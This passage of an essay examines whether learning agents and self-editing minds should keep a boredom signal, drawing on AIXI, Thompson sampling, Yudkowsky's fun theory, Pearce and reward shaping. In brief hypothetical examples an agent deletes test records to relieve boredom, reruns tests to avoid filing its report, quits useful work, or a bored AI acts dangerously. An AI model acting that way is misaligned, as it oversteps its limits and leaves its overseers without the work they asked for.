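The next day the agent does the same calculation and gets the same answer. Running the tests can't change the odds, because the results would be exactly the same in the hell world as in the ordinary possibilities. The agent could find out which is true only by leaving. Even if the other module gave the maximum reward forever, leaving would be worth less than 0.01.

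The 1 per cent can be any positive share. For any loop with a nonzero expected reward, there is a dogmatic prior that keeps AIXI in it. The agent leaves only if it comes to expect almost no reward from staying. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and sticks to a policy that gets every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them right. It does this even though it calculates correctly from its beliefs.

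A boredom signal that is just a penalty in the reward won't get an agent to leave if the agent plans ahead and fears that hell lies elsewhere. The signal seems like a good safeguard because it responds to the agent's record and not to those fears, but the agent will expect hell to be boring too. The penalty then lowers the value of both options, and the agent stays. To get it moving, the signal would have to bypass the calculation and act on the choice directly.

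Leike and Hutter agree that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but they point out that nobody has a good definition of a natural one. This weakens the objection that nobody would build an agent with such strange beliefs. AIXI's starting probabilities depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. One could require a language that translates easily into an ordinary one and back, but programs written for the ordinary language need only about seven extra bits to run in a dogmatic one that leaves 1 per cent of the probability for ordinary worlds. Someone would also still have to decide which language counts as ordinary.

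The problem disappears if the agent is sure that it can recover from any mistake and it looks further and further ahead over time, because the best Bayesian policy then explores enough. But a milder form of the problem doesn't depend on contrived beliefs. AIXI learns to predict the results only of actions it takes. An agent that wrongly thinks a module isn't worth opening will go on thinking so, because it never opens the module.

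### Making the agent look

Thompson sampling gets around the dogmatic prior by drawing a hypothesis at random, with each hypothesis's chance equal to its current probability. The agent acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then updates its beliefs and draws again. With the dogmatic prior, about one draw in a hundred is an ordinary world in which leaving is safe. Eventually the agent acts on one of these draws, opens another module and finds that there is no hell.

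*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that, in any countable class of environments that contains the true one, the expected gap between how well a Thompson sampling agent does and the best it could do from its current position shrinks to zero. The true hypothesis never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it.

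Thompson sampling may also explain some of Rentschler and Roberts's results. When they trained their model to maximize only the current round's reward, it still explored the slot machines about as well as before. Later rewards can't explain that exploration, and Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model had learned to imitate Thompson sampling.

The randomness can waste many pulls. Suppose there are 101 levers. One always yields 0.99 points, another always yields 1, and the other 99 yield nothing. A reasonably impatient Bayesian agent pulls the 0.99 lever every time and gives up 1 point over 100 pulls. A Thompson sampler randomly guesses which lever yields 1, pulls it, and guesses again if it yields nothing. It tries about 50 levers on average and gives up about 50 points to gain an extra 0.01 points per pull once it finds the best lever.

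A worse problem is that some mistakes are permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, considered agents guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. They proved that such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated unless the true environment offers it near-perfect rewards forever.

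Cohen and colleagues first show that the agent has to try everything. Even if it has tried some sequence of actions a thousand times and gained nothing, there is still a computable world that fits the evidence and in which the next attempt brings maximum reward forever. An agent with this guarantee can't ignore that world, so it has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after every failure. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and less than 1 per cent after 500. It can avoid being destroyed only by losing access to anything that could destroy it, which they count as incapacitation.

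One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think so, but it bothered him that he could never rule it out and might be missing something wonderful.

An agent that calculates can leave a question like that unanswered. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a button that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a second button that gives nothing until some unknown time, after which it gives 1. The agent starts with a 50 per cent belief that the second button will never give a reward, and it values each step's reward at nine tenths of the one before. Trying the second button at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, which is more than the first button's 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the button will never give a reward rises to 99 per cent. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most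 0.455, so the agent is right to stop trying for good.

The feature that traps AIXI under the dogmatic prior also keeps it alive in a dangerous world. How much exploration to force on an agent depends on whether it can undo its mistakes. A fault-finder working on a copy of the software can safely try almost anything, but one with permission to delete live records can't. The same applies to a boredom signal that acts directly on choices, if it is strong enough to stop the agent from ever settling on a policy.

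An agent can also leave the exploring to someone else. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that uses something like the dogmatic prior on purpose. Its real rewards are between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward could be as low as some large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, by those beliefs it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose, so it sticks to what it knows. To avoid getting stuck, it hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another program, whenever its prospects look poor and at random times that become less frequent.

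Ebtekar and Cohen proved that this agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time. They also proved that it won't do anything novel that a simple enough rule could pick out until a mentor has done it. The fault-finder's mentor might be an engineer who occasionally opens a new module while the program watches. The agent's safety and much of its exploration are therefore only as good as the mentor's judgement.

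### What exact calculation costs

AIXI is uncomputable, so no real agent can use it. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that finite computation can't approximate AIXI's own policy, though it can approximate policies that are almost as good. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to keep improving steadily.

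Much smaller problems are hard too. Suppose the fault-finder has ten modules and 30 days, and each day in a module goes either well or badly. There are 20 possibilities for each day and about 10³⁹ for the month. Many of these give the same tally of good and bad days for each module, but merging them still leaves about 19 trillion tallies, whereas a boredom signal like the bird's needs only two running averages.

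The Gittins index makes the problem much smaller by evaluating each module separately. A single module has only 496 possible tallies over 30 days. But Gittins's problem has no deadline, so the number of possible tallies is unlimited, and *The Gittins Index* (2025) notes that even for coins with an unknown bias, people generally rely on approximations or bounds. A more patient agent has to look further ahead, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially as it does. *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016) describes the calculation as intractable when the agent values the future almost as much as the present.

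The index also assumes that a module doesn't change while the agent is elsewhere, and that the agent can't learn anything about one module from another. Neither is true of most software, because programmers edit code all the time and tend to repeat their mistakes. According to the 1996 survey, nobody had found an equivalent of the index for problems with delayed rewards.

A practical agent can't search through every possible future, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) warns that without some other incentive to seek varied experience, it may get stuck in a poor position. Rewards for novelty or surprise take less computation than a full search, but *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that they can lead an agent to watch a flickering display instead of making the one observation that would answer its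 question.

A rough calculation takes much less computation, since the formula for one day's trial needs only one multiplication and two subtractions. Its weak point is the 1 in 10 chance, which the program has to guess before opening the module. If the true chance is 1 in 100 and 30 days are left, the trial loses about 2 faults on average instead of gaining 14. A program needs experience to guess well, such as having opened hundreds of modules, so the case for replacing the signal is strongest for an experienced agent doing familiar work.

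The fault-finder could combine the two methods by keeping its running averages, which take almost no computation, and doing the calculation only when they drop. But a module that yields a steady 4 faults a day would never trigger the calculation, even if an unopened module would yield more, so the program should also do the calculation every few days, however well the work is going.

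## The case for keeping it for its own sake

If Yudkowsky is right that people now want novelty for its own sake, a person who could edit boredom away would have a reason to keep it, however well calculation worked in its place. Replacing boredom with calculation loses nothing if boredom is only a way to find better options.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the most important human qualities. He calls any such list "a fool's errand", but he gives two tests for what belongs on it: losing any one of these qualities would remove most of the future's expected value, and humans might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these three.

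### A future spent on one perfect day

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind that has almost every human value except boredom. The mind finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. It is efficient and enjoys every moment, but Yudkowsky thinks such a future would contain almost nothing of worth.

A made-up example shows how one missing value could matter so much. Suppose the best day is worth 10 the first time, and a thousand other days, all different, are worth 5 each. A mind with a thousand days to fill can either replay the best day each time or live through the others.

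| What a repeat of the best day is worth | Best day, 1,000 times | 1,000 different days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 every time | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Half as much as the time before | 20 | 5,000 |
| 6 every time after the first | 6,004 | 5,000 |

The first row describes a mind without boredom, and the second a mind that gets bored quickly. They agree on how good each day is the first time, but the first mind values the replay twice as much as the varied life, while the second values the varied life 250 times as much as the replay. A powerful agent could therefore get nearly all of human value right and still fill the future with something people would consider almost worthless.

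The third row shows that the replay is a disaster only if repeats lose most of their value, an assumption not everyone shares. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008), one reader wrote that a pleasure is still real the second time. Another, commenting on *In Praise of Boredom*, pointed out that interest recovers. Strawberries every six months may never match the first ones, but they don't have to keep getting worse.

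*Value is Fragile* describes two similar minds. The first feels as if it has made an important discovery or helped a friend, but never does either. Everything also feels new to it, though nothing is, so a feeling of novelty isn't enough for Yudkowsky. The second makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He isn't sure such a mind is possible, but the case explains why consciousness is on his list. Sympathy plausibly belongs there for a related reason, since a mind without it wouldn't care how anyone else's life went.

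A superintelligent mind without a sense of boredom would use the values it already has to decide whether to give itself one, so intelligence alone would not necessarily lead it to do so. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that wants only titanium cubes. The AI can correctly predict that if it made itself want happiness, it would never want to change back, but it refuses because there would be fewer cubes.

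The same reasoning gives a mind that already values novelty a reason to keep its boredom. Such a mind can foresee that without boredom it would happily replay one day forever, and it declines to remove boredom because it doesn't want that future now. The argument gives no reason to acquire a taste for novelty to minds that lack one.

### Peer and the table legs

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character named Peer lives happily without boredom. He is a Copy, which Egan's page on the novel describes as a software simulation of a person's brain and body that runs in virtual reality. A warehouse next to his workshop holds the 162,329 table legs he has carved. He can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000, but he doubts he will, because a program called his exoself imposes a new vocation on him at random intervals and he thinks the next one is overdue.

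Just before he took up woodwork, Peer read all the higher mathematics in the central library and proved several new results in group theory. It didn't bother him that no other mathematician would ever see them. Before that, he wrote more than 300 comic operas in Italian, French and English, and staged most of them with puppets. Earlier still, he studied the brain for 67 years, until he was satisfied that he understood consciousness. He now prefers to think about table legs, but each of these pursuits absorbed him completely at the time.

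Yudkowsky quotes this passage in *Complex Novelty* and calls it "utterly horrifying". He could see himself carving one table leg if he had something to learn from it. But the latest leg taught Peer nothing that he hadn't learned from the previous 162,328, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is barely experiencing time. Peer enjoys the work only because he modified himself to enjoy it, and Yudkowsky says Peer might as well have chosen noughts and crosses.

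Yudkowsky writes as if Peer had used up everything more interesting than table legs. One commenter instead read the novel as saying that the exoself picks tasks at random, and that table legs happened to follow several harder ones. Another, who used Peer's name as a pseudonym, argued that random choice is the best strategy for someone in Peer's position. Peer believes he has infinite time, in which random choice would eventually take him through every kind of fun his mind can have.

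On this reading, the exoself is a partial substitute for boredom. It stops Peer from spending eternity on one activity without making him feel restless, but it doesn't track whether he is still learning. It could have ended his brain research a year before he understood consciousness, and it let him go on carving table legs long after he had learned all he could from them.

Random choice is also a slow way to try everything. Suppose there are 1,000 vocations and the exoself picks one at random each time, with repeats allowed. On average, Peer would need about 7,500 turns to try them all, while someone who avoided repeats would need 1,000. At 67 years a turn, that is about 500,000 years instead of 67,000. The delay would matter only to someone with finite time.

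Peer's life also shows that valuing variety is different from valuing boredom. He gets variety from a timer, and another agent could get it from a good plan. So an agent that wants variety for its own sake could delete its boredom signal, as long as it kept that preference and had another way to satisfy it.

*Against Against Boredom* also offers a reason to keep the signal. It argues that eliminating boredom "optimizes for our feelings and not our well being". If people are bored because their lives lack interesting things, removing the boredom does not add any. The same discussion compares boredom to pain. People can make the world less painful without losing the ability to feel pain, and more interesting without losing the ability to be bored. This is a good reason to keep an accurate signal, but a weaker reason to keep one that a rigged clock can fool.

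### What counts as new

To Yudkowsky, something is novel if it can teach a mind anything that the mind's earlier insights don't cover. Replaying a video game level with slightly different colours therefore isn't novel. Neither is random noise, or a problem so hard that the mind learns nothing from failing at it.

How much an activity can teach depends on the mind doing it. The first Rubik's Cube teaches a newcomer general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second cube may still be fun but teaches less, and even a larger cube won't be as new as the first. Yudkowsky doubts that a chimpanzee could learn any of this, however many cubes it had.

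Some commenters thought he underestimated table legs. One imagined Peer finding something crawling in the 89,402nd piece of wood and having to rethink his theory of table legs. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates chances from past cases, shows how much Peer could still be learning. After n sound pieces of wood in a row, it puts the chance that the next one is faulty at 1/(n + 2). The first sound piece lowers this chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. The 162,330th would lower it from 1 in 162,331 to 1 in 162,332, a change of about 4 in 100 billion. Peer never quite stops learning, so the objection has to be that he learns too little, which requires someone to set a minimum.

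A taste for novelty would be a burden if novelty ran out, and smarter minds use up novelty faster because they learn more from each problem. Yudkowsky replies that learning also brings new problems within reach. For example, solving the Rubik's Cube makes it easier to invent group theory.

Yudkowsky also mentions the Busy Beaver problem, the problem of finding the longest that a simple computing machine of a given size can run before it stops. For machines with one to five internal states, the answers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. No single program can work out the answer for every size. Yudkowsky considers this suggestive but not conclusive evidence that there will always be something new to discover about larger machines. Even if he is right, people may not want to spend eternity on such discoveries. One commenter was more horrified by the thought of proving theorems forever than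 by a life of pure pleasure.

### Whether people want this kind of novelty

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or only his own. In a comment on LessWrong, he wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. They may buy a new car every year, but they do it to show their status, not to learn anything.

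One commenter replied that these lives look repetitive only from a distance, because the same people don't eat the same food every day or see the same film on every trip to the cinema. Another suggested that people value learning more when they think about their lives in general than when they decide what to do today. A third contrasted people who can enjoy the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have each new game in Final Fantasy, a series of long adventures. That contrast supports Hanson, unless the Mario Kart players are noticing something new in every race, as a fourth commenter suspected.

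The button experiment by Seiler and colleagues gives each side some support. People chose variety that earned them nothing, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the pictures taught them little, so people may be content with much shallower novelty than he has in mind.

A separate objection is that people want novelty only for what it brings them. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* calls boredom a poor example of a human value because it is "fairly high level and is instrumental to other values", and suggests that avoiding pain is a better one. A commenter replied that this confuses why a trait evolved with why a person values it. Even friendship evolved only as a means of passing on genes. But people find boredom unpleasant in itself, so the commenter thought it was more or less directly a term in the brain's reward function. Similarly, fear of heights evolved because falls kill, but people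 would have it even if they grew up somewhere it was no use to them.

The post's author answered that boredom is also useful within a person's lifetime, because it leads people to find worthwhile things to do, and that curiosity is probably partly learned. These claims are compatible, since a drive can be both innate and useful. Commenters on *In Praise of Boredom* noted that players don't get bored with making Mario jump, because jumping gets them somewhere. This suggests that boredom depends on progress towards a goal as well as on novelty.

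Boredom wouldn't be worth keeping just because it was a term in the brain's reward function. Pain is unpleasant in itself too, yet few people would regret a future in which nothing hurt. The commenter who defended the reward-function view also thought a designer who cared only about an AI's capabilities should give it boredom in "childhood" and let it fade to zero as the AI learned better strategies.

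Yudkowsky's argument works only if people, on reflection, prefer a varied life to a repetitive one they would enjoy just as much. Facts about the brain can't settle whether they do. Hanson, who read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still rejected the conclusion of *Value is Fragile*, doubted that most people share Yudkowsky's intuitions about which futures are desirable. I think the one-perfect-day case is still persuasive, but it shows only that people want some variety, not that they want a constant supply of new insights.

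### Which minds the argument covers

In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) define a function, fun(x, y), which is true when mind x can turn information y into knowledge and x either has never done so before or enjoys the process, or both. Euler, for example, already knew from Euclid that there are infinitely many primes, but he could still enjoy finding a different proof. Peer's carving also counts as fun by this definition, because he enjoys the process.

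On this account, whether an activity is fun or boring always depends on the mind doing it. Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest that fun could be specific to humans, although some animals seem to have it. Other minds might enjoy things that humans find tedious, or have kinds of fun that humans can't imagine. Yudkowsky can accept all this. He describes human boredom as "a particular algorithm" that evolution happened to produce, and he thinks humans have to protect it because most other minds wouldn't.

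Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence like the paperclip maximiser, except that it wants to eat tasty cheesecake. After trying every plausible kind, it would turn nearly all of its billion galaxies into the best kind it found. It would know that humans would find this boring, but it wouldn't care, and it wouldn't be making a mistake by its own values. Giving it a pill that made it love novelty would be like giving a person a pill that made them love opening car doors. Opening car doors is useful for getting to the shops, but loving it wouldn't make anyone better at shopping.

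Language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. A model that came to value novelty in this way would have its own reason to keep that preference, though what it counted as novel might seem strange to people.

An AI that serves people, by contrast, doesn't need to get bored itself. If it has a lot of control over their lives, it does need to care about variety in those lives, or it might give them the same perfect day forever. But the fault-finder can run the same test a thousand times without making anyone's life duller, so this argument gives it no reason to keep its boredom signal.

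The argument applies most directly to people who can edit themselves, such as Peer, because the repetition would fill their own lives. It is less clear whether the argument covers an artificial mind that has experiences but little else in common with humans. In his early essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), Yudkowsky concedes that the whole discussion assumes minds will keep part of the human cognitive architecture indefinitely, and he calls it "rather shaky" for that reason.

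## The case for turning it down or removing it

Boredom is unpleasant, and people put up with it because it gets them to do something better. If there were nothing better to do, the unpleasantness would have no benefit, and someone who could edit their own mind would have a good reason to turn it off.

*Utopic Nightmares* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for turning down or removing boredom in a future where people control their surroundings almost completely. It accepts that boredom has been useful, partly because it drove scientific progress. But each new advance may eventually improve life by less than boredom worsens it. At that point people could remove boredom, or directly control when and how they feel it. The post compares this to how people already stop seeing those who make them miserable.

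It also anticipates the worry that controlling our emotions would make life predictable, and so less exciting, and replies that people could edit that too. The same reply works against any complaint about how the edited life would feel, so a good objection has to be about something other than feelings.

### When restlessness stops paying

Suppose boredom lowers someone's wellbeing by 1 unit a day and prompts them to try ten new things a year. Each has a 1 in 10 chance of being a lasting improvement, worth 1 unit a day for the rest of their life. With 30 years left, a year of boredom takes away 365 units and adds about 10,950. Once they have found most of what suits them, the chance might fall to 1 in 1,000. A year of boredom then adds only about 110 units and still takes away 365. Boredom lowers their wellbeing overall whenever the chance is below 1 in 300.

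For someone with 30,000 years left, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 300,000, because even a rare improvement lasts so long once found. In a far future where people live for millennia, the case for giving up restlessness is therefore weaker than it first seems, unless no improvements are left to find.

Some commenters on *Utopic Nightmares* doubted that they would. One had heard that people, when asked what income would be enough, tend to name about ten times their own, however much they earn, because they can't imagine what they would do with more. Another argued, much as Yudkowsky does with the Busy Beaver problem, that mathematics will never run out of new problems.

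These are good reasons to keep searching, but an agent can search without being bored, by calculation or out of curiosity. The second commenter objected more personally that it would be morally repugnant to edit one's own mind to stop caring about learning. Removing boredom while keeping the love of learning would avoid this objection, if the two can be separated.

The argument for editing is easier to accept when the agent can't drop a repetitive task. Suppose the fault-finder must run the same 5,000 safety checks before every release, and nearly all of them pass every time. A boredom signal would keep lowering the score of this work and pulling the program towards modules where it might find a fault. The checks still have to be done, so the signal can only make the program do them late or badly. The program should therefore turn the signal off for the checks only.

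### The 162,330th cup of tea

*Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception* rejects the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that eternal life would inevitably become intolerably boring. If people could edit boredom, it would no longer be inevitable. But a life might still be boring in another sense, even if the person living it felt fine.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if technology made their efforts unnecessary and human nature "fully malleable". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, people in such a world could edit away boredom, so the main problem is that they might feel happy and fulfilled yet be objectively wrong to feel that way.

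An astronaut can be bored on the way to the Moon, and someone else can be enthralled by counting blades of grass. Removing boredom would help the astronaut but wouldn't make counting grass more interesting, though the person counting might never notice.

Bostrom points out that interest isn't the only thing that makes an experience worth having. A few decades of study might use up what Shakespeare can teach someone, but tea is "quite renewable". The 162,330th cup, which he imagines someone drinking on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one from a century earlier. (That is about two cups a day. It is also one more than the number of table legs in Peer's warehouse, which can hardly be a coincidence.)

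The pleasure of drinking tea returns because it fades mostly through satiation, which passes in a few hours. Since people don't drink tea to learn about it, a boredom signal based on learning progress would treat it like an exhausted module and push them away from something still worth having. This supports exempting tea and many other everyday pleasures from boredom, as Yudkowsky would exempt breathing, but not removing boredom from activities that people value because they learn from them.

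Bostrom is less sure about art. Someone who lived for a billion years might run out of interesting works, and he suggests they could then adjust their standards for what is interesting to notice finer differences. But if they kept doing this, they could eventually find table legs as interesting as Shakespeare. He is more persuasive when he compares a life without further growth to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but keeps producing new patterns. Such a life would be repetitive at one level and varied at another.

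Bostrom also suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, objects that he never says how to weigh these values against each other. The case for editing boredom away depends on that weighing. If pleasure counts for nearly everything, removing boredom is an easy decision, but if an interesting life matters much more than a pleasant one, removing it achieves little and may lead people to settle for too little.

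### What a bored machine might do

Elpidorou raises a different worry in Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* (2020). He argues that smarter and more autonomous machines will probably have something like boredom, and that it may make them dangerous. Besides the experiments on shocks and sadism, he mentions people who set forests on fire or stole a tank because they were bored. An advanced AI's need for engagement could grow faster than its opportunities for it. Confining the AI for safety might then make it more dangerous, so its keepers would also have to entertain it.

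Elpidorou expects machines to have boredom because learning agents need it. Without it, they might learn the same fact over and over or sit idle with no plan to change. If he is right, removing the boredom signal, which seems like the obvious precaution, would make a learning agent safer partly by making it worse at learning. An agent that had finished learning would lose less by removing it.

Findings about bored people also may not apply to machines. Danckert (2023) suggests that people do harmful things when bored because boredom is so unpleasant that they will try anything to relieve it. A program's boredom signal need not be that strong. Suppose the fault-finder's current module scores 4 and deleting old test records scores 1. A boredom penalty of 2 leaves the module ahead, while a penalty of 4 puts deletion first. Capping the penalty at 2 would prevent this, and the program could still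 switch to any module scoring 3. Elpidorou's warning is therefore a better argument for turning boredom down, and for controlling what else the agent can do, than for removing it.

### Feeling better on a plateau

*Against Against Boredom* is a direct reply to *Utopic Nightmares*. Its objection that removing boredom improves people's feelings and not their wellbeing rests on a simple model of an agent. V stands for how good the agent's real situation is, which the post measures by how many future states the agent can still reach. A dead agent can't reach any, so its V is zero. What the agent feels is a separate quantity, R:

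R = dV/dt + c

Here dV/dt is how fast V is changing, and c is a constant built into the agent. When V stops improving, dV/dt is zero and the agent feels only c. This would be endless bliss if c were positive and endless suffering if it were negative. According to the post, humans have a strongly negative c, which they experience as boredom.

Suppose V starts at 10 and levels off at 20:

| Step | V | Change in V | R if c = −2 | R if c = +3 |
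|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | +4 | +2 | +7 |
| 2 | 17 | +3 | +1 | +6 |
| 3 | 19 | +2 | 0 | +5 |
| 4 | 20 | +1 | −1 | +4 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | −2 | +3 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | −2 | +3 |

Raising c from −2 to +3 makes the plateau pleasant, but V stays at 20. The edit could also hide a decline. If V started falling by 2 each step, the edited agent would still feel +1, and an agent that judged its situation by its feelings would think it was doing well.

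The post compares negative c to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse option. An agent at the top of a small hill has to go down before it can climb a higher one, and boredom might get it to go down.

But a constant can't do this by itself. Suppose there is a route off the plateau on which V falls by 3, then rises by 5 and by 8, reaching 30. With c at −2, three steps on the plateau total −6 and the route totals +4. With c at +3, the totals are 9 and 19. The route is better by 10 in both cases because c is added at every step, on or off the plateau. Whatever c is, an agent that can see the whole route will take it, and one that looks only one step ahead will refuse it. The constant does matter to an agent with a rule such as "try something else whenever R is below zero", which leaves the plateau if c is −2 and stays there if c is +3.

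*Utopic Nightmares* answers in its comments section that a sufficiently advanced society would understand the landscape well enough to know whether it was stuck on a small hill. This is correct if the society has that knowledge. If 20 is the highest V that anyone can reach, there is no better route to find, so staying loses nothing and a negative c only makes people suffer.

Another commenter overstated the case in replying that the only way to recognise a small hill is to walk far enough away from it. A good enough model can show what lies elsewhere, just as a calculation can sometimes replace a trial. The commenter also pointed out that landscapes change, as when the place that had suited the dinosaurs stopped suiting them. An agent that removes its boredom because its model shows nothing better will therefore need some other reason to check the model again.

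The post cites Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should take down a fence until they know why it is there. Someone following this principle could set boredom's strength to zero, which is easier to undo than deleting it, and schedule a regular search for anything better.

### Keeping the information without the suffering

The philosopher David Pearce argues that biotechnology should abolish all suffering, and he proposes a way to keep the information boredom provides without the discomfort. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he predicts that boredom will be "neurophysiologically impossible" within a few generations.

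Pearce at first had a simpler idea. As a teenager he learned that animals never tire of having the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated, and he concluded that everyone could be perpetually happy. He later decided that "Information-sensitivity must be conserved", as he told the interview series What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher?. Someone who feels equally wonderful whatever happens has no reason to do or learn anything. Pearce therefore wants wellbeing to rise and fall with events but stay above zero, which he calls "gradients of bliss". A stale activity would still feel good, but less good than a fresh one.

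He makes the same proposal for pain. Nerves that signal an injury now connect to pain cells, and he suggests connecting them instead to cells that produce less pleasure than their neighbours. A hand on a hot stove would then feel less pleasant than a hand anywhere else, so people would move it. He calls such replacements "functional analogues of aversive states", and points out that robots already avoid damage without any sign of suffering.

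Pearce takes seriously the worry that happy people would get stuck in a state far short of the best. He replies that even this would be much better than the present, and that some people want to get stuck in paradise. He also argues that raising the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, makes people find more kinds of activity rewarding, so he thinks it would make ruts less likely, though still possible. Drugs that block dopamine have the opposite effect and reduce novelty-seeking.

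His claim that every moment could feel like a breathtaking revelation fits badly with his other claims. He reasons that things can feel new or familiar whether or not they are, as in déjà vu. But if everything felt equally new, people could no longer use the feeling to tell what was new. For that, the thrill has to be weaker for things a person has seen many times.

It also matters whether people would respond to these differences when everything felt good. Pearce himself writes that during euphoric mania it is hard to see how anyone could think something was wrong. A more hopeful example is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose rare genes leave her unusually cheerful and almost free of pain. In a later interview, Pearce and Joy (2025) discuss her as evidence that lives built on gradients of wellbeing aren't pure speculation, and Pearce says that scientists should study people like her for pitfalls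 that aren't obvious. He also concedes in the manifesto that unpleasant feelings might prove indispensable for some kinds of critical judgement or self-examination.

### Does the signal have to hurt?

Reinforcement learning offers a way to test the logic of Pearce's proposal, though it can't show what a brain needs. The numerical version of the proposal is to add the same constant to every reward, so that the lowest rises above zero and the differences between them stay the same.

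Suppose that, after the boredom penalty, the fault-finder gets a reward of −2 a day from a stale module and +3 a day from a fresh one. The program weights each day's reward at nine tenths of the previous day's, so a steady reward of 1 a day forever is worth 10 in total. Staying with the stale module is therefore worth −20, and moving to the fresh one is worth 30. If the designers add 5 to every reward, the modules give 3 and 8 a day, so staying is worth 30 and moving is worth 80. Moving is still better by 50, even though both rewards are now positive.

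This holds for any constant. In a task that never ends, adding b to every reward changes the value of every policy by b / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the best policy stays the best. The formula appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025). A boredom signal doesn't have to be negative to change the behavior of an agent that knows the value of its options.

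An agent that is still learning may behave differently. Suppose the fault-finder starts with an estimate of 0 a day for both modules and always picks the one with the higher estimate. With the original rewards, it tries the stale module first, gets −2, and lowers its estimate for that module. The untried module's estimate of 0 is now higher, so the program opens that module and gets 3. With the raised rewards, the program gets 3 from the stale module, which is more than the 0 it expects from the other. It stays there and never finds the module that gives 8.

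*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) demonstrates this effect in a small grid world. Shifting every reward down left the best policy unchanged but helped the agent find it much faster, beating even a standard method that counts visits to encourage exploration. Shifting rewards up makes agents more conservative. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) explains that a downward shift leaves the agent's starting estimates too high, so each action it tries earns less than it estimated and it tries another.

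The agent explores because its results fall short of what it expects elsewhere, which can happen even when those results are positive. If the designers who add 5 to every reward also raise the starting estimates from 0 to 5, the stale module's reward of 3 again falls short and the program moves on. By the same logic, people whose lives were always pleasant would need to expect even more from things they hadn't tried. Raising their mood without raising their expectations could leave them content with the first good thing they found.

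The constant causes a different problem when the agent can end the task. Suppose the fault-finder can file its final report, which gives a reward of 10 and finishes the job, or keep rerunning old tests at −1 a day. Filing is worth 10 and rerunning forever is worth −10, so it files. After the designers add 5 to every reward, filing gives 15 once, while rerunning gives 4 a day, worth 40 in total, so the program does better by never filing. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a constant shift can change the best policy when a task has an end.

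Lowering every reward by the same amount can make an agent quit too soon. If useful work gives a reward of 1 a day and quitting gives 0, the agent keeps working. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes the reward for working to −1 a day, for a total value of −10, and the reward for quitting to a single −2, so the agent quits. A boredom signal that was negative during every activity would have this effect on any agent that could stop altogether.

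The designers could correct the upward shift by crediting the program, when it files, with all the later 5s it would otherwise miss. These total 45, so filing is worth 60 and rerunning 40, which restores the original difference of 20.

So a boredom signal that never hurts can work, but only if its designers also adjust the agent's expectations and the rewards for finishing. Whether that is worth doing depends on whether the program can suffer. Pearce believes that no digital computer can feel anything. If he is right, changing −2 to 3 prevents no suffering in the fault-finder. Someone who thinks the fault-finder might suffer has a reason to make the change.

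## What happened when learning agents were given curiosity and boredom

A boredom signal is worth keeping as a tool only if it steers an agent well. Since 1990, researchers have tested this by building agents that reward themselves for discovering things and lose the reward when nothing is left to discover. Some of these agents crossed mazes and learned video games without seeing the score, but others got stuck in front of a source of random noise.

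### Error and improvement

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early curious agent in his 1990 dissertation. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and it earns a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. This draws it to places its model can't yet predict. As the model learns a place, the errors and the reward shrink, so the agent goes elsewhere. Schmidhuber called the agent "bored" at that point.

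Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that such an agent will concentrate on the random parts of its world, where the errors never shrink. He proposed rewarding improvement instead. A second network learns how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation, and the agent's reward is the change in that reliability. At time t₀, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of this sum over all later times t:

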